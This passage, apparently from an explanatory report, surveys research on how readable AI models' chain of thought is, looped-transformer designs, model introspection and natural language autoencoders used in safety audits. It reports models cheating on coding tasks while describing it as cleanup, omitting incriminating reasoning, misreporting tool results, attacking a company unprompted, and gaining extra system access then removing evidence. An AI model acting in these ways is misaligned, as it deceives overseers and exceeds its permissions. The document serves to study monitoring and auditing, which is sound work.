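They ask developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to publish the results. OpenAI did this in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which defines monitorability as how well a second model, the monitor, can tell specific things about a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint affected its answer. This is narrower than faithfulness, since it concerns one fact at a time. The score is the rate at which the monitor spots an influence that was there, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that there was none. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, and one that always reports an influence scores zero.

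Most leading models did fairly well, and reading their reasoning worked much better than monitoring only their actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that the texts omitting a hint were longer, because OpenAI varied how long models reasoned, while Anthropic compared texts that mentioned the hint with texts that didn't.

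OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint meaningfully. The reasoning the models wrote before replying revealed more than their replies did. People who ask a chatbot for its reasons and read only the reply therefore get the less informative text.

OpenAI also found that a large model reasoning briefly can be about as capable as a smaller one reasoning at length, but the smaller one is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing power and gives up a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

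### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is one of the new designs that worried Korbak and colleagues. An ordinary language model sends its activations through each layer once before producing a word. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends them through some or all of the same layers again first. Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model that runs all 22 of its layers twice. Each word therefore goes through 44 layers of calculation, although the model stores the adjustable numbers for only 22.

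This reduces how much a model needs to write. As a crude illustration, suppose a calculation needs 100 steps in a row and each layer can do one step.

| Model | Layers of calculation per word | Words needed before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once | 22 | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B: 22 layers, run twice | 44 | 2 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B: 48 layers, run four times | 192 | 0 |

Real models need far more text than this, because a word carries much less information than the activations that produce it. But a model that can use more layers before each word can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning.

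An ordinary model with 44 different layers would need as many words as Nanbeige, so Raschka argues that looping does not by itself hide a model's reasoning. Looping adds calculation before each word, much as extra layers do, and the model can still write a chain of thought. But in the experimental design that Korbak and colleagues cite, the user can choose 64 loops without enlarging the stored model. This makes it easier to add a lot of depth, although each loop still takes computing power.

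### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless". In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Wildeford pointed out that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack.

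Pachocki replied that the depth of calculation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Raschka notes that ordinary layers could also produce twice GPT-4's depth, though he thinks Astra probably uses looping.

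Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper with Korbak.

It is unclear how strong the temptation will be. Kahn cites studies in which looped models needed 50% to 90% less computing power for the same performance. Raschka describes SMELT, a September comparison of models that were roughly equal in size and took about the same computing power to run, which estimated a saving of only 7% to 18% in training.

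### What changed in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and said the same day that the model's monitorability had fallen. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that omits or plays down the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also writes no reasoning, or almost none, more often than Sol. When the company compared reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly closed on several tests, but on two it remained even when the reasoning was long. One of these two tests added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had in 2025.

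However, Astra's final answers on that test acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did. So reasoning written before the answer does not always disclose more than the answer itself.

The wording can also make an action look more innocent. When the two models cheated on certain programming tasks, Sol tended to write that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often presented the same behavior as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording makes Astra's explanation more plausible and less faithful than Sol's.

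The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra solved problems that take people about 31 minutes half the time, while Sol had the same success rate on problems that take people about four minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. When Astra did write out its reasoning, the institute could generally follow it, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

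If the measurement is roughly right, many tasks that recently required written reasoning no longer do, so explanations for them now depend on the model's habit of writing its reasoning out. Astra is also much better than Sol at leaving revealing information out of its reasoning when asked.

### How much of this is due to looping?

Pachocki attributes the decline to other causes. Reasoning models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to grade many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning ungraded. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything.

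OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the design do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It also found that this control increases with models' ability to work without written reasoning. But extra depth could improve that ability, so the correlation doesn't rule out that looping contributes to the control. Pachocki's factor of two doesn't rule it out either, because it compares Astra with GPT-4 and doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

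Raschka offers a more ordinary reason for the shorter texts: capable models make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more text to reach similar results, but nobody considers Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. Raschka also describes an August 2026 experiment in which a small model that fed its activations forward from one word to the next wrote shorter reasoning without losing accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not test whether the shorter texts were less faithful.

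On the public evidence, Raschka is right that looping has not been shown to be the cause. But he goes too far in saying that the only valid concern would be looped models presenting fake reasoning more often than others. Missing reasoning is a loss for anyone seeking an explanation, even when the model didn't need intermediate steps to reach the answer, and whether the reasoning is missing because of looping, a larger network or better training.

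Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers must not make AI more capable if that makes it harder for people to scrutinise. Pachocki still hopes to make chains of thought more informative, but he also wants to train monitors that read a model's activations directly. These could pick up reasoning the model never writes down.

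## A model trained to describe its own internal features

One way to read a language model's activations is to train a copy of the model to describe them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own activations and compared them with other models trained to describe the same activations. They were testing what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to describe its own internal workings "more accurately than other models trained to explain them".

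The term comes from philosophy and refers to the special way people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, whereas anyone else would have to watch it to find out. Li and colleagues' hypothesis concerns only which model gives the better description, not how a model gets its knowledge. Barez and colleagues hypothesise more broadly that, with the right prompting or training, a model can use internal information that nobody could reliably recover by studying its behaviour. A model could outperform others in Li and colleagues' test without using such information.

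### Adding a concept and asking whether the model notices

Some of the evidence comes from models with no special training in describing themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude could detect patterns for particular concepts when they were added to its activations. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then explained the experiment to Claude and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In some trials, Lindsey added a pattern while Claude processed the question and wrote its reply.

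A trial counted as a success only if Claude said it detected an injected thought and named the right concept before the word had appeared in its response. If the word had already appeared, Claude could have inferred the concept from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the commercial Claude models reported an injected thought. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

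Most trials failed, some in odd ways. After Lindsey added the pattern for "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When Lindsey asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the pattern.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model for its reasons. Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude's reply where the word made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude tended to say it had meant the word. Claude's account of an earlier output therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. Nobody has shown that this is true of its account of how it adds 36 and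 59.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause of this ability in open models. Before it was trained as a chatbot, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a pattern about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it detected 10.8% of the patterns at one strength and gave no false alarms. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when its developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

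Chatbot training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without a pattern. Gemma detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Detecting a pattern and naming it depend on largely separate parts of the network. Gemma detects an added pattern when features that respond to it switch off others that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

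### Inserted thoughts and strange prompts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that these reports depend on activations, but doubt that the models recognise that their activations have been altered. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true in exactly the same cases, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have scored just as well.

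Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had detected some injected thoughts with very few false alarms, but they also often reported an injected thought after the obsession prompt. When the researchers then let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither". The researchers could not run the test on the Claude model Lindsey used, because it is not available outside Anthropic.

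Other apparent successes may not require access to activations. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations on short descriptions of good and bad conduct. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy on some of these labels with a simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing the input words before any layer had processed them. Similarly, a model can sometimes tell whether its developer has set it to choose words more or less randomly, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a study in which a different model could tell just as well from the same text.

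Singh and colleagues say a model introspects in the strong sense only if it represents something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the network got too large. It might be right every time without representing anything about the network's state. Lindsey says the Claude experiments do not directly demonstrate such representations.

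### Feeding in an activation as if it were a word

Explaining an answer takes much more than noticing that something is unusual. Li and colleagues trained models to say what an activation represents and what it does. They call the model under study the target and the model that describes it the explainer. Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. To test self-explanation, they started the explainer as a copy of the target and trained only the copy.

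The researchers began with features, since others had already broken down the activations after each of Llama's layers into about 131,000 of them, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude to trace how it adds numbers. Each feature is a list of 4,096 numbers. The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which a language model had described each feature after seeing examples of text that activated it. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be described as "city names".

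Llama also converts each word of a prompt into a list of 4,096 numbers, so the researchers could write a question such as "What does … mean at layer 12?" and put the feature's list in the gap, where a word's list would normally go. Training made the explainer more likely to reply with the catalogue's description.

To test the explainers, the researchers held back 50 features from each layer. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how closely each new description matched the catalogue. The table below shows these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

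They also tested full activations, which combine many features and have no entry in the catalogue. A simulator, another language model, read the explainer's description E and predicted how strongly each word in a set of texts would match the activation it described. The score is

$$100 \times \text{average over texts of } \operatorname{corr}_t\bigl(h_t \cdot v,\ \hat a_t(E)\bigr)$$

where v is the activation being described, h_t is the target's activation at word t, and â_t(E) is the simulator's prediction. The correlation is high if the words that the description picks out are the ones that really match. A third test used the same score for the difference between the activations for two similar sentences.

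| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random start | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned start | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
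| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbour method copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. Self-explanation beat it on all three tests, so the explainer had learned to do more than look up similar examples.

The comparison with Qwen3-8B supports the hypothesis, especially for full activations. Scores on full activations matter more to someone asking about a particular answer, because the answer depends on the whole activation. Qwen learned to describe single features fairly well, but it described full activations worse than even the untrained copy of Llama did. The untrained copy's score is generous, because the researchers fed in each activation at five strengths and kept the best description. Even so, Llama seems to have had most of its ability to describe full activations before the training.

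### Why the larger model did worse

Llama-3.1-70B is a much more capable model, but its activations are lists of 8,192 numbers, so the smaller model's activations have to be translated before it can use them. It scored 63.9 on held-out features when the translation started out random and improved only during the explanation training. The researchers then tried training the translation first, so that the smaller model's activations on ordinary text came out close to the larger model's own. That raised the score on held-out features to 74.1 and the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

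Much of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from representing things differently. Qwen's translation step also had a random start, and the main comparison does not include a Qwen explainer with an aligned translation step. Aligning it might also close some of Qwen's gap.

Results from two models closely related to their targets point to the same explanation. Llama-3-8B has the same design as Llama-3.1-8B, similar training and very similar activations, and it described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions scored 57.1 on held-out features, compared with 43.5 for the target itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Taken literally, the hypothesis is false in that case, because another model described Gemma better than Gemma did. Li and colleagues' results fit a weaker claim, that a model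 and its close relatives describe it better than unrelated models do.

The shared representations also mean the self-explainer needs less training data. With 1,024 examples per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, it reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, or about 54, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score, or about 25. The nearest-neighbour method needed the full set to reach 58.5. Good descriptions of features are expensive to produce, so this could be the most useful result for a developer who wants to explain a new model.

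### Swapped activations and removed hints

The other two kinds of question are about causes. For the first, Li and colleagues gave the target a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. They replaced the activations at one word, in one block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. The explainer was given the prompt, the position and the replacement activation, and had to predict the result. About half of the swaps in the data changed the answer, so always predicting "no change" would be right only about half the time.

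For the second, the researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target's answers with and without it. The explainer, which received only text here, had to predict how removing the hint would affect the target's answer. The table shows how often explainers correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Question | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it | Target, untrained |
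|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Swapped activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The "other model" is Llama when Qwen is the target, and vice versa. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being better at the task.

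But the explainers may not have got much of this from the activations they received. A Qwen explainer trained without the replacement activation still predicted 59.9% of the swaps correctly, which was better than Llama did with it. Qwen's advantage seems to come mostly from reacting to the prompt as the target would, rather than from reading the activation.

This kind of advantage does not appear in every experiment. When Karvonen and colleagues tested edits to real conversations, the same two models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. The hint test always involves the same kind of cause, whereas these edits vary widely, but it is not clear which difference between the experiments explains the results. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

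### Introspection, or a shared code?

Singh and colleagues argue that Li and colleagues' result "follows from the architecture". A model already works with its own representations, while any other model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the first model's advantage is like that of someone reading notes in their own shorthand, and it does not show that the model has a separate ability to examine itself.

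The results for Llama-3-8B and the aligned 70B model support this objection. "Architecture" is perhaps too narrow, since models with the same design can still learn different representations, but the objection applies to any two models that represent things in nearly the same way. A similar model can't introspect on the target's states, yet it describes them just as well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a similar finding from an earlier study of models' judgements about language, where the similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports.

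Li and colleagues can accept most of this, because their hypothesis is about accuracy and they found that descriptions tend to be better when activations are similar. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call the result introspection, a word that suggests the model could also answer questions unlike those in its training.

For a lender that only needs accurate explanations, the name makes little difference. Shared representations are a good reason for a description to be accurate, and they favor starting the explainer from the target model or a close relative instead of the most capable model available. The distinction matters more when nobody can check the answer, because the lender has little reason to trust a learned translator on kinds of questions that its developers never tested.

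In a 2025 experiment, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, using five facts about each option. They gave each fact a random importance, and the training data contained only the choices. When they asked the model how heavily it weighed each fact, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choices left out of that training. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Such self-reports could be useful, but the experiment doesn't settle whether the model introspects, because it may have stored facts about its preferences during training rather than observed how it made a decision.

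A similar report from a loan model could reveal that the model gives too much weight to the hour when someone applies. The report would describe the model's general behavior but wouldn't explain its decision in a particular case.

### From a feature to a reason

Li and colleagues ask three kinds of question, and answers to the one about features come least close to explaining why a model acted as it did. Suppose a language model refuses the woman who applied at one in the morning, and an explainer correctly reports that one of the active features represents late-night times. The feature may have caused the refusal, or it may only reflect that the prompt contains the time. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of the features active in a model and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better than one that saw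 only the conversation.

The question about the hint is much closer to what she needs, because the lender could ask whether the decision would change without the hour. But a counterfactual test would answer that question directly. If there were thousands of possible changes to consider, the explainer would save time by picking out the most promising ones, which the lender could then test on the model itself.

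The explainer is also no longer the model that made the decision. Li and colleagues keep the target fixed and acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. If a developer replaced the target with the trained copy, the training answers would describe the old version. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because Guo and colleagues found that a model trained to explain its behaviour came to describe its changed behaviour better than it described the behaviour in its training answers.

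Errors in those answers are harder to deal with. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score. Only about 27 were plain mistakes by the explainer, and in roughly 44 cases the catalogue's description was vague or wrong. For example, the catalogue described one feature that responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not" as technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described it as phrases that express contrast.

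The explainer can avoid some errors in its training data, probably because they follow no consistent pattern. But it would probably learn a mistake that recurs in the catalogue, such as describing every feature for late-night times as "customer service", and the judge would then give it the highest score for repeating that mistake. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a test that does not depend on the catalogue. A language model writes new text from the description, and the researchers check whether the text activates the feature.

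Swaps and removed hints don't have this problem, because running the target model gives the correct answers. Li and colleagues still write that such self-descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios", and a loan refusal would presumably count as one.

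## Translating a model's activations into text: natural language autoencoders

The explainers trained on Neuronpedia could learn only from existing descriptions, many of which were vague or wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, the higher the description scores.

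An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short paragraphs of English, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts such as Steerling-8B's.

Activation oracles, an earlier approach, answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that oracles trained on a variety of tasks matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. But developers can train an oracle only on questions with known answers, and its users have to know what to ask. An oracle can also guess from the question, which an NLA can't do because it isn't given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles too, and one of them invented a reason for an answer about electronic locks that had nothing to do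 with the conversation.

### From numbers to words and back

The researchers ran the model they wanted to study, called the target, on a text and recorded its activation at one word. For the Claude models, they usually recorded it about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The recorded activation takes the place of a word in the prompt, as in the experiments on Llama. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, and a third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages. The reconstructor keeps the model's layers only up to the one where the researchers recorded the activation, and a simple adjustable formula converts its output into a guess at the original activation.

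Training tries to make the average error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

Here h is the original activation, z is the text and ĥ(z) is the activation rebuilt from it. The double bars with the square mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. Since the size of this error means little by itself, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

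$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, each a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for a text about elephants and (0, 1) for a text about loans.

| Stage (invented figures) | Elephants rebuilt as | Loans rebuilt as | Average error | FVE |
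|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| After training on summaries | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| After training on reconstruction | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.80 |

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training starts with summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these by reading snippets of text and describing what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

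After that, the summaries are no longer needed. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to recover activations more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

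### Why a good score does not make the text true

The loss compares activations and doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In the example, the verbalizer could write "tennis" for the elephants and "soup" for the loans, and the FVE would still be 0.80 once the reconstructor had learned this code. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score therefore shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text describes what the activation does.

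The text stays readable because the verbalizer starts out writing like Claude's summaries and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the readable English produced by the finished NLAs contained a hidden code. They shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the score dropped only slightly each time. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, codes did develop when Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on template stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could not use.

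Readable text can also be almost entirely false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, 99.3% of the NLA's claims about the text were untrue, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from honest summaries.

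This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67, so a little accurate text can account for most of the score. In another run, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed it within 100 rounds, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up space. So training removes useless words more readily than false ones.

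### A rhyme changed from rabbit to mouse

A stronger check is to edit the text and see whether the target model behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a couplet. Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". Before Claude had written any of that line, the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit.

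The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

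The new endings are better evidence than a reconstruction score because Claude wrote them. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the addition may simply have made Claude more likely to write that word.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but a line in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they made a random addition.

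Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA had captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice but point out that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. Their objection seems right, though it matters more to someone who wants to know what Claude "thinks" than to a developer who wants to change the behaviour. The effect was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

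### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, Claude gave a Russian answer to a message that mentioned vodka. The vodka doesn't seem to have caused this, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

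The researchers examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before Claude wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed to be treating the users as native speakers of those languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found examples of this when they searched the data.

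This is the most convincing of the cases because the faulty data confirm the hypothesis independently of the NLA. It also shows the advantage over an activation oracle, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian. The descriptions could be useful here without being accurate in every detail, because the researchers only needed them to work out where to look.

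### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release

Anthropic investigated the language switching during a pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6. In the same audit, Claude sometimes misreported its tools' results. In one test, the researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and used it instead of the tool's result. Circuit tracing, the method that revealed how Claude adds 36 and 59, supported this account.

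The text also mentioned deception, but only at the word where Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

Anthropic also used the NLA to look for signs that Claude recognised when it was being tested, since a model that does so may behave better than it would in real use. They translated the activations at 50 random words of each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reported that this happened in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, though Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

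The true rate is unknown, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they added a pattern associated with being tested to Claude's activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change the same way. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 words. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than Claude's own written reasoning did, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

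The researchers tested NLAs in an "auditing game", in which they knew the correct answer in advance. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that grades its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The training data included a fake Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

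That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual quirks. It also gave no benefit when the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the fake study, because a search for "reward model" found the study almost immediately. The descriptions from an NLA that read a later layer did not include the motive.

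Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Investigators can confirm the removal from the record of the model's actions, but the motive is much harder to check.

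### Invented names and quotations

NLA descriptions often include false statements about the text the target model was reading. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) gives an example in which the text states that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description contains three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". But it is right that the text is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames end in "ell", as "Grizzell" does.

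Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text. Another judge received only the description and had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
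| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions therefore contain a lot of useful information even though most of their claims fail the check. The measure in the first column may be somewhat too strict, because a correct statement about the model's own processing could count as unsupported by the text.

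For Opus 4.6, accuracy varied with the kind of claim. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures of 64% for claims about the theme, 28% for claims that name a person or thing, and 24% for specific details such as quotations. False claims are still usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real collection of such records that the passage did not mention.

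Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also translated the activations at the last ten words of each text and found that claims recurring in several of the translations were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too unreliable to judge individual claims. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions of Qwen's activations and found that the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of them. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher.

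Findings differ on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the Qwen experiment with honest summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, with phrases such as "likely university setting". The reward covers only claims that someone can check against a text, so it gives no direct credit for being right about the model's reasoning, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

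### Does the verbalizer read the activation or guess?

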